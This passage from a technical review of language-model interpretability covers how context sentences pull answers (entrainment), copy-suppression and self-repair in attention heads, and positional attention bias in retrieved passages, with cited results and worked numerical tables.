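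entrainment = (1/n) Σ [log p(token i | context, question, earlier tokens) − log p(token i | question, earlier tokens)]

where "earlier tokens" are those that come before token i in the reply. On factual questions, the average score for six models was 2.02, which means that the context multiplied the probability of a typical token by about 7.5.

This score probably includes a good deal of induction, because "Paris is part of" comes before "France" in both the context and the reply. Only the first word of the reply lacks such a cue, so the score is less informative about promotion without a cue than Niu and colleagues' measure is.

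Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. Average accuracy fell from 74.1 to 55.9 percent with a true statement about another subject, and to 46.5 percent with a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". Instruction-tuned models were much less affected. The true statement cut accuracy from 79.4 to 44.7 percent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2 to 73.0 percent in the tuned version. These figures don't measure how many of the new errors named the country in the context.

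Entrainment weakened as models grew. On opinion questions, Qwen3's score fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. The effect of true statements placed before factual questions also shrank with size, but the effect of false statements about the question's subject rose slightly.

Whether size helps depends on the context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the logits of single tokens in two older model families. In one family, the answer in a related fact gained 7.06 logits in a model with 111 million parameters but 3.90 in one with 13 billion, while the right answer's gain rose from 1.35 to 3.34. But a random word's gain also rose, from 0.82 to 1.97. False statements about the subject of the question lost about three quarters of their effect, the opposite of Liu and Chu's exception. Larger models thus appear to handle a parallel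 fact better, though even in the largest model of this family, the related fact's answer gained slightly more than the right answer.

Liu and Chu then trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations in each of the six models. They changed the loss so that the pressure to switch off heads fades once the model prefers its normal answer over the one in the context sentence. They also added a penalty for changing the model's predictions when there is no context. They then selected the heads that at least eight of the 16 masks switched off. These *shared heads* made up 2 to 4 percent of all heads.

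| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a true statement about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| As many random heads as shared ones | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| The relation's own mask | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

Reducing entrainment more doesn't necessarily produce more right answers. Masking the heads learned for a single relation almost eliminated entrainment in that relation, but masking the shared heads improved accuracy more, even though it removed only about half of the entrainment. The relation-specific masks did more damage to the model's ability to answer at all, which would cancel part of their benefit.

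### A true fact about another subject

Zheng and Shi's prompts come closest to the Halden error. A typical prompt is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Here Beijing is the gold entity and Tokyo is the distractor. Like the passage on Halden Foods, the first sentence is true, has the same form as the question, and is about a different subject.

They built such prompts for 19 relations in four families: associations (a doctor and a hospital), attributes (a banana and yellow), parts and wholes (a wheel and a car) and categories (a sparrow and a bird). Every answer was a single token, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B. They kept a prompt only if the model preferred the right answer without the added fact and the fact then lowered the margin by at least 0.5. Of 2,280 test prompts, 1,722 qualified, with an average drop in margin of 3.86 logits. Fewer than half of the attribute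 prompts qualified. The results therefore exclude cases in which a parallel fact makes little difference or helps.

Zheng and Shi measure how much of the lost margin a mask brings back:

recovery = (masked margin with the added fact − original margin with it) / (original margin without the added fact − original margin with it)

Suppose Beijing leads Tokyo by 9 logits when the model is given only the question, and by 5 when it is also given the sentence about Japan. The added fact reduces the lead by 4 logits. A mask that restores the lead to 8 has a recovery of 3/4, or 0.75. A mask that raises it to 11 has a recovery of 6/4, or 1.5, and leaves Beijing further ahead than it was with the question alone.

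They ranked the heads by the values learned in the search and switched off the top 80, about 8 percent of all heads. The table compares sets of 80 heads found in different ways. The association column includes capitals.

| Source of the 80 heads | Recovery on associations | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All relations together | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| The relation's own family | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| The relation's own family, without the heads in the first row | 0.88 | 0.96 |
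| The relation itself | 1.61 | 1.40 |

Switching off random sets of 80 heads gave an average recovery of −0.09, so the effect depends on which heads are switched off. It also requires many heads. Switching off the top 20 from the search over all relations gave a recovery of only 0.21, while switching off the top 40 gave 0.72.

Recovery is the mask's gain in logits divided by the loss the added fact caused, so an average of 1.46 does not mean that the mask repaired 146 percent of the errors. The mask raised the margin by 4.90 logits on average, about one more than the added fact had lowered it. The same mask also changed the margin by about one logit, apparently toward the right answer, when the prompt contained no distracting fact. Much of the excess may therefore be a general shift toward the right answer, unrelated to copying. Small losses inflate the score further. A gain of 1.5 logits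 counts as a recovery of 3 if the loss was 0.5 logits, but only 0.5 if the loss was 3.

Zheng and Shi also ran a more limited test, which gave a lower figure than zeroing the heads. On 100 prompts, they replaced the shared heads' outputs at the final position with the outputs from the same question without the added fact. This restored 60 percent of the lost margin, by raising the right answer's score and lowering the distractor's. Zeroing also removes the heads' outputs at every earlier position, while this test keeps the heads working and undoes only the added sentence's effect on them at the final position. The 60 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how much of the harm passes through these heads at that position.

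### Relation-specific or shared heads

Niu and colleagues found different numbers of heads for different relations and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular relations or tasks. Zheng and Shi propose instead that a core of heads serves all relations, while some heads matter more for one family of relations and others matter for a single relation.

Comparing lists of heads can't settle whether two relations share a mechanism, because the search returns a different list each time. When Niu and colleagues repeated it five times for capitals, it selected between 60 and 96 heads. They divided the number of heads that two runs had in common by the number that appeared in either run, and got between 0.32 and 0.55. Random selection would give 0.03 to 0.05. The overlap is well above chance, but low enough that two relations could share one mechanism and still produce quite different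 lists.

One of Zheng and Shi's figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. They report that 75 of the 80 heads in the common set, which came from the search over all relations, also appeared in at least one relation's own set. But 19 random sets of 80 would include about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence, because a single relation's set shared about 33 heads with the common set, compared with 6 expected by chance. By Niu and colleagues' measure, that is an overlap of about 0.26, not far below the overlap between their two least similar repeats for capitals.

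In a more informative test, Zheng and Shi switched off the heads found on one relation while testing the model on another. The margin rose by an average of 2.80 logits when the two relations came from different families and 3.16 when they came from the same family. It rose by 4.72 on the relation used to find the heads. Switching off heads found on a relation from a different family therefore produced about 59% of that gain. The three gains ranked in the same order in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

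Niu and colleagues' results also support this. Their 36 capital heads increased the margin on all 14 other relations. For largest cities, they raised it from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as that relation's own heads did (to 13.35). For tools and their uses, they raised it from 4.70 to 6.53, about a quarter of the increase from that relation's own heads (to 12.31). The tools mask had 66 heads, which may explain part of that difference.

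The evidence thus favours a common core of heads, with additions that depend on the relation. But the core isn't indispensable, since average recovery was still 0.96 when Zheng and Shi excluded the shared heads from a family's ranking and switched off the next 80 instead. Evidently, switching off many other heads can produce a similar effect.

The gap between 1.46 and 1.40 is weak evidence about which kind of mask works better, because the search over all relations ran for 650 steps and the separate ones for 450, and the separate masks did better on two of the four families. The two kinds differ more clearly in their side effects. On questions from another dataset with no distracting fact, the original model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9 percent of the time. With the shared heads off, the figure was 84.1 percent. With a single relation's heads off, it averaged 78.5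 percent, and turning off the capital heads lowered it to 72.3 percent. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model uses to recall that kind of fact, while a search on many relations favours heads that promote distractors across relations. Liu and Chu found the same trade-off in accuracy.

### When both answers are in the prompt

In all of these head searches, the model already has the right answer in memory, so a mask that only stopped it from reading the added sentence would have a recovery of 1. The searches also don't penalize masking a head that copies right answers, because no training prompt contains a right answer to copy.

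With the Halden passages, "Peter" and "Ruth" are both in the prompt, so entrainment should raise the logits of both. This can explain why "Ruth" is a candidate at all, but entrainment favours "Ruth" over "Peter" only if something makes its effect on "Ruth" larger, such as wording closer to the question. In the earlier example, "Peter" has a logit of 14.2 and "Ruth" has 15.0. If a mask removed 4 logits of entrainment from each, they would drop to 10.2 and 11.0. The margin of "Peter" over "Ruth" would still be −0.8, and some word from outside the passages might now have a higher logit than either name.

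Zheng and Shi checked whether their shared mask harms the use of context. It did not harm spelling correction or translation from a few examples. A harder set of 272 prompts included invented mappings, which the model can learn only from the prompt. On this set, the share of right first choices stayed at 31.6 percent, but the share of cases with the right answer among the top ten tokens fell from 66.9 to 61.0 percent. The largest losses were on mappings with made-up labels. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence of harm in *EXCISE*. On medical questions, masks of this type made models avoid whichever option an added sentence pointed to, even when it was correct.

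## Heads that suppress copies, and repair after ablation

Copying heads raise the logits of names in the prompt, and some later heads lower them. Researchers call the later ones *negative heads* because they seemed to work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names, two late heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly performs one function, which they named *copy suppression*.

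### How a head suppresses a copy

Their example is the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and", where earlier layers predict a second "love" and L10H7 lowers it, which helps "war". In the Halden prompt, the same process would take three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the prompt. Here, a copying head has written "Ruth" into the final position.
2. The suppression head's query at the final position reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to "Ruth" in the third passage.
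3. The head writes against the token it attends to, which lowers the logit of "Ruth".

The query in the second step comes from the model's own provisional answer. Nothing in the process depends on whether that answer is correct.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for these steps in the head's weights. To test the third step, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to a single token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the". To test the second step, they gave the head a query that contained only the prediction of one token, and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token scored highest 95.7 percent of the time. The match was much weaker when the query held the token's input encoding instead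 of its prediction, which suggests that the head doesn't simply match similar vectors. That was a possibility because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to compute logits.

They then stripped the head down to these two functions on real text. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token in question. The share of the head's effect that this explains is

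explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(removed)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from their original values. "Removed" means that an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the output. The result was 76.9 percent.

The stripped head kept 82 percent of L10H7's average benefit to the model's predictions, but only 45 percent by a measure that counts helpful and harmful changes alike. In a stricter test, the researchers computed the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, which preserved 25 percent of the effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61 percent. The evidence is therefore good on which tokens the head suppresses, but part of what directs its attention remains unexplained.

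### Correcting a wrong founder or lowering the right one

A head that lowers the logit of whichever founder is ahead can help or harm the model's answer. The logits in this table are invented, and each pair gives Peter's value first and Ruth's second.

| Founder in the lead | Logits before suppression | Change from the head | Logits after | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 14.2, 15.0 | −0.2, −1.5 | 14.0, 13.5 | −0.8 → +0.5 |
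| Peter | 15.0, 14.2 | −1.5, −0.2 | 13.5, 14.0 | +0.8 → −0.5 |

The head corrects a wrong-passage answer in the first row and causes one in the second. Suppression changes the answer only if it lowers the leading name's score by more than its lead. A weaker head that lowered the leading founder's score by 0.7 and the other founder's by 0.1 would only narrow the gap to 0.2.

In GPT-2 small, the negative heads usually don't change the model's top prediction. They make "Mary" less likely, but "Mary" still ranks first. On web text, L10H7 lowered the probability of the correct token almost as often as it raised it, but it helped on average. It also made the model less overconfident.

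*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives better evidence that suppression can correct an error. It tests Pythia models on the same two-name sentences at different points in training. Early on, the models prefer the wrong name, the "John" that occurs twice. At its worst point, Pythia-160M ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 31.7 percent of cases. Heads that copied "John" were already active, but the head that later lowers the score of "John" was not. It gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention, compared with 93 percent at the end of training.

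Dahiya and Blondin then replaced only that head's weights in the early model with its final weights. The mean margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and the right name now scored higher in 68.7 percent of cases. The same transplant also turned the margin positive in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But part of the improvement may come from steering other heads, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Attention to a repeated name also doesn't show that an earlier prediction of "John" triggered that attention, which copy suppression requires.

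In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a case where suppression leads to a wrong answer. They told Llama-2-7B-chat to answer truthfully without using a particular word. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3 percent of the time. The researchers then changed the instructions to address "an obedient assistant from California". The probability of "California" fell to 17.7 percent, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring one suppression head's output from the earlier prompt made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 percent.

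Mentioning the right answer in the prompt thus caused the model to suppress it and give a related wrong answer instead. But the prompt also included an instruction to avoid a word. An ordinary question about Halden Robotics has no such instruction, so the presence of "Peter" in the second passage may not have the same effect.

### General suppression or suppression of falsehoods

Ortu and colleagues suggested that these heads suppress false statements. They found that strengthening L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, made GPT-2 small give the remembered fact more often when the prompt contradicted it. Another possibility is that the heads suppress copying in general, and the copied statements in these prompts happened to be false.

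Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two accounts against each other. When they repeated the original experiment, multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised the share of true answers from 4 to 53 percent. They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads acted only against falsehoods, strengthening them should not have lowered the share of true answers. But the share fell below 70 percent, as it did in the larger Pythia-6.9B, where most of the other answers were words such as "the" or "also".

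The results favour general suppression, although a tenfold increase in attention is far outside a head's normal range. They also suggest that memory explains less of the original improvement than it seemed to. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With the heads strengthened, the model gave the true answer in 71 percent of those cases, but in only 23 percent of the others.

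In the Halden prompt, "Peter" and "Ruth" are both copies, so strengthening heads of this kind would be likely to lower both.

### Suppression in larger models

McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three that most opposed the right name in two-name sentences. They also found weaker suppression in Pythia models. Campregher and colleagues' experiment extends the evidence to Pythia-6.9B, where the heads are more specialised. One head favoured the answer in the prompt when the answer was a place and the remembered answer when it was a language. A head that suppresses copied cities might therefore have little effect on copied founders.

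The study of forbidden words covered models with up to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 35 of 1,057 components were enough to produce the full suppression of a forbidden answer, and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34. The ten most important heads in the smallest model gave the forbidden word 20 percent of their attention on average, compared with 0.9 percent for the remaining heads. Most of these ten also lowered the scores of the tokens they attended to. But the heads differed considerably, and the researchers could not fully explain what directed the attention of even one.

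Newer models also have heads that suppress a particular answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified one in Gemma 3 12B that suppresses the answer the model would have given without the negation in the question. Undoing the change in what this head took from the answer tokens raised that answer's probability by about 14 percent. In this study and the one on forbidden words, something in the prompt calls for the suppression, so neither shows that these models have a head like L10H7, which suppresses copies in all kinds of text.

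### Why ablation can understate a copying head

Suppression also distorts the experiments that researchers use to find copying heads. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Ruth" and a later head subtracts 1.8 in response. If an experimenter ablates the first head, the second has less to suppress. The next table shows the logit of "Ruth", using invented numbers. All other components together contribute 13.8, and the logit of "Peter" stays at 14.2.

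| Run | Copying head | Suppression head | Backup head | "Ruth" | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | +3.0 | −1.8 | 0 | 15.0 | −0.8 |
| Copying head ablated, later heads frozen | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | 12.0 | +2.2 |
| Copying head ablated, suppression head responds | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 13.5 | +0.7 |
| The same, and a backup head starts copying | 0 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 14.5 | −0.3 |

The copying head contributed 3.0 logits to "Ruth", but removing it in the third row lowers "Ruth" by only 1.5. This compensation is called *self-repair*. In the last row, the model still answers "Ruth", so an experimenter who checked only the answer might conclude that the copying head did not contribute to the error.

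The second row gives the head's *direct effect*, which direct logit attribution measures. The last two rows give possible values of its *total effect*, which includes the response of later components. The total effect is the right measure for deciding whether to switch the head off to improve answers, but it understates how much the head contributed to the original error.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of this compensation comes from suppression. In GPT-2 small, they ablated the three main name mover heads and recorded how each later head's contribution to the margin changed. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39 percent of the total change. When they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with input from sentences about other people, the negative heads no longer attended more to "Mary" than to "John". Their attention therefore depends on what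 the name movers copy.

Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads. Unlike the copy-suppressing heads, they attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it. They also seem to respond to a different signal, because removing the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output had little effect on most of them.

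The 39 percent figure applies to one model and one type of sentence. It is also a share of the repair, so it doesn't measure what fraction of the name movers' lost contribution the negative heads made up for.

### Other causes of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of the network at random during training, although an earlier theory held that models learn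 to compensate because of dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of layers and used ordinary text, in models up to Llama-7B. Repair was common in the later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's score.

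Part of the repair involved no other head or MLP. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows:

new logit = (S / S′) · (old logit − direct effect)

Here S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and the logits are relative to the average over the vocabulary. Suppose "Peter" has a logit of 14.2, of which the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. After the ablation, the logit is 1.02 × 13.7, or 13.97. It drops by 0.23 instead of 0.5, so the 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

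This problem affects the logit margin much less. If "Peter" had led "Ruth" by 0.8 and the head had no effect on "Ruth", the margin would fall to 0.31 with the rescaling and 0.30 without it. Normalisation multiplies both logits by the same factor, so it can't change which is higher, whereas suppression and backup heads can because they act on particular names.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small groups of neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. Many such neurons normally lower the logit of the token that the head promotes, and lower it less when the head is ablated, as a copy suppression head does. But different neurons compensated on different prompts, so an experimenter can't find them once and hold them fixed.

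They recommend path patching, which can keep later components from responding, or holding the divisor constant during an ablation. They also advise against setting outputs to zero, because this disturbs the length of the stream most. They consider partial repair a modest problem for deciding which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. It is more serious for borderline heads and for comparisons between a head that has a backup and one that doesn't.

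Layers also oppose one another without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared each layer's output with the next layer's in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the next layer's output pointed partly in the opposite direction, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, some layers wrote in the direction of the missing output, as in self-repair. The next layer cancels some directions in the previous layer's output almost completely and reinforces others.

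Unlike copy suppression, this correction affects nearly every token, whether or not a word has been copied, and comes mostly from the layer immediately after. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence about suppression, does not show it, so the amount by which ablation understates a head's effect in GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to newer models. The number of corrections per token also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens further into a text, so they may matter more in long prompts full of retrieved passages. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layers and did not follow individual names, so it isn't known whether these corrections tend to remove right or wrong candidates.

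### Candidates in separate passages

No published study appears to have tested copy suppression among candidate answers of the same type that appear in separate passages. The experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia use two names in one sentence, where the wrong name can be identified because it is repeated. Campregher and colleagues use prompts that state only one answer, while the competing answer is stored in the model's weights.

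*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a somewhat closer case, in which one prompt contains rival word endings. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model must then give the form that means "many big", while a nearby example shows the form for "one big". Six of the 17 models had a strong bias towards copying the example. Silencing the heads that favoured the copied ending made that ending less likely in several models, but the bias remained. In a separate experiment, a penalty during training nearly eliminated such heads' attention to the copied ending, but the model still never produced the right form.

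Lowering a distractor is therefore not always enough to produce the right answer. But Yang and colleagues did not test heads that suppress copies. Their models also had to assemble the right form from parts, whereas "Peter Lang" appears in full in the second passage.

A direct test would compare prompts like the Halden one that the model answers correctly with those it gets wrong. If suppression causes some of the errors, "Peter" should be the top answer in the layers before the suppression head but not after it, and patching in that head's output from a prompt the model answers correctly should restore the right answer. If suppression normally prevents errors, the head should respond more weakly to "Ruth" on the prompts the model gets wrong.

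## Theory and measurement of positional attention bias

Moving the passage on Halden Foods from the middle of the prompt to the end can change how much attention it gets, and therefore which founder the model names, even though its wording stays the same. Researchers call this *position bias*. It affects attention generally and is distinct from the index of entity groups that models use for binding. It may be one reason why early values intrude in some update tasks.

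### Why early tokens gain influence

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, a rule known as *causal masking*. Over several layers, this rule favours the start of the prompt even if the attention heads have no positional bias.

A prompt of four tokens is enough to show why. Let the first three stand for the three Halden passages and the fourth for the final position, and suppose that every token spreads its attention equally over the tokens it can reach. After one layer, the final position holds an equal mixture of all four tokens. In the second layer it averages the four positions again, but these now hold mixtures themselves. Position 1 still holds only token 1, which also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Token 1's share of the final position is therefore

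1/4 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48, or about 52 percent

The same sum gives shares of 27 percent to token 2, 15 percent to token 3 and 6 percent to token 4. The first passage now counts about 3.6 times as much as the third.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share of influence approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, whatever the text and even when attention is unequal. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every layer passes a little more influence back toward the start, and causal masking stops any of it from returning. The proof assumes one attention head per layer, weights that stay within a fixed bound, and no residual stream. Real models have a residual stream, and in them influence doesn't collapse onto the first token.

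### Distance decay and the residual stream

Most models also have a *position encoding*, which lets attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi, one common type, subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for each token of distance, which multiplies the weight by e^(−m). Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Wu and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, RoPE also weakens attention to distant tokens, but much more gently than ALiBi.

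Decay favours late tokens within a layer, while masking favours early ones across layers. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues found that the influence of a token x positions back, after t + 1 layers, is proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

up to constant factors. The first term counts the routes by which information can cover x positions in t + 1 layers, and it grows with distance. The second term shrinks with distance. Their product is largest at about x = t / (e^m − 1), so extra layers move the peak toward the start of the prompt and stronger decay moves it toward the end.

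This formula has a single peak, so it doesn't by itself predict a dip in the middle. The residual stream accounts for the dip, because it lets each token keep part of its own state. The table extends the four-token example and gives each token's percentage share of the final position. "Decay" means that the attention weight halves with every step back, and "residual" means that half of each layer's result is the token's previous state.

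| Case | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, equal attention | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Two layers, equal attention | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Two layers, decay | 18.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Two layers, equal attention, residual | 25.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Five layers, decay, residual | 26.0 | 23.3 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

In the third row, the peak is one position back, as the formula predicts for t = 1 and e^m = 2. The fourth row is U-shaped, but the high value at the end belongs to the final position, which is part of the question. The last of the three passages still has the least influence in that row. The middle passage has the least influence only in the last row, which combines masking, decay and the residual stream, and the margin is small.

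### Before and after training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the equal-attention case for long prompts. With no residual stream, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 for the start of the prompt, 1 for the end) after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For two layers, this gives 2.3 a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at nine tenths. Adding the residual stream produces a spike at the last token. The derivation assumes random weights, equal attention and a fixed residual share, and leaves out the MLPs and normalisation.

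To test this, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B model random weights and measured how strongly its final state responds to small changes in each of 2,048 input tokens. The profile matched the theory with a rank correlation of 0.99, with or without RoPE. Its lowest point was about one hundredth of the peak. The factorial in the formula suggests a far deeper dip, since 1/23! is about 4 × 10⁻²³, but routes that skip some layers through the residual stream account for much of the difference.

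In the trained version of the same model, the U-shape remained and the ratio rose to about 1,000. High influence also spread from the last token to the final 10 to 15 percent of the prompt, where a last passage might be. When the prompt consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, sharp peaks appeared at the boundaries between them, while the untrained model had none. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't remove the architectural bias. But the comparison covers only one small model, and a model can be sensitive to a token without retrieving a fact from it.

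The theory also holds for larger trained models if it accounts for how much each layer adds to the residual stream. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured this share layer by layer in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They then predicted how influence would vary with position and compared the predictions with measured sensitivity. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without the residual stream. For the ALiBi models, the calculation based the attention pattern only on the mask and the position encoding, not on the text. However, the main tests used prompts of 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how far these position profiles explain failures to retrieve a fact.

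Training data can also contribute. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find one item's label among eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured early items, but accuracy did not dip in the middle. The dip appeared when the right item was always first or last in the training examples. Models may therefore use the middle poorly partly because of where useful information tends to be in their training text.

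### Weak use of the middle, then and now

Nelson Liu and colleagues named the effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2024). They put the one passage that answers a question at different positions among retrieved passages that don't, and models did worst when that passage was in the middle. In *Found in the Middle* (2024), Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B and 20 passages. Accuracy was 71.9 percent with the right passage first, 47.3 percent with it tenth and 50.7 percent with it last.

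They also examined 712 questions that Vicuna got wrong when the right passage was in tenth place. For each one, they found the passage whose wording was most similar to the model's answer. In 74 percent of cases, that passage was among the ten that received the most attention, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The answers were particularly similar to the first passage, even after the researchers shuffled the order. This suggests that Vicuna often took its wrong answers from passages in positions that receive more attention. But shared wording doesn't prove that an answer names an entity from that passage, and the link with attention is only a correlation.

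More recent models are much less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 20 passages, putting the right passage in five positions. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, with the models' thinking modes off.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
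| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Vicuna's gap on a similar English test was about 25 points. Each figure here is based on 500 questions, so chance could explain much of a gap of 2 or 3 points. On multiple-choice questions, where only the order of the answers changed, asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap for most of them. The gap fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points in Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4.

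### Place in the prompt or distance between facts

When a question needs facts from two passages, a model might fail because one passage is in a position the model uses poorly, or because the two are far apart. To separate these explanations, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, divided 18 passages into a first, middle and last block of six. In one test, both relevant passages were in the same block, one to five places apart. In the other, they were in different blocks.

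On questions from MuSiQue, accuracy depended much more on which block contained the passages than on the distance between them, at least within a block. It varied by an average of 8.3 points between blocks, but by only 1.9 points with distance. In Ministral-8B, the difference between blocks reached 14.8 points.

When the two passages were in different blocks, accuracy was closer to that of the weaker block. Ministral answered 29.7 percent of questions correctly with both passages in the first block, 18.7 percent with both in the middle, and 21.5 percent with one in each. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect" because the last figure is below the average of the other two (24.2 percent). The name is a little strong, because if the model found each passage independently, with a chance that depended only on its block, accuracy would be about 23.6 percent, not far from the observed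 figure.

The researchers then told the models which two passages held the answer. With both relevant passages in the last block, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points, so the models could often combine the facts once told where they were. But the instruction also removed the need to choose among 18 passages, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of position alone. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did as well with all 18 passages as with only the two relevant ones.

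Similar passages can also hide position bias. On questions about invented news events, accuracy depended little on the position of the relevant passages when the other passages came from the same series of events. When the others came from unrelated series, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.3 percent with the relevant passages in the first block and 58.5 percent with them in the last. A small accuracy gap between positions therefore doesn't show that a model has no position bias, since similar passages can affect accuracy at every position.

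### Changing the bias inside the model

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether biased attention causes the loss in the middle. They assumed that the attention a passage receives is roughly the sum of two parts:

attention(passage, place) = relevance(passage) + bias(place)

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy passage in each position and recorded how much attention it received. Subtracting this from the attention a real passage receives in the same position estimates the real passage's relevance, up to a constant. With 20 passages and the correct one in the middle, the correct passage ranked among the top three by raw attention in 21 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent after the correction. Positional bias had therefore obscured good information in Vicuna's attention about which passage mattered.

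They then *calibrated* the model by redistributing attention in the last 16 of its 32 layers according to estimated relevance. The next table gives the accuracy of Vicuna and Tulu, another 7-billion-parameter model, with 20 passages before and after calibration. SynthWiki's questions are about fictional people, so the models can't answer from memory.

| Model and questions | Right passage first | Tenth | Last |
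|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

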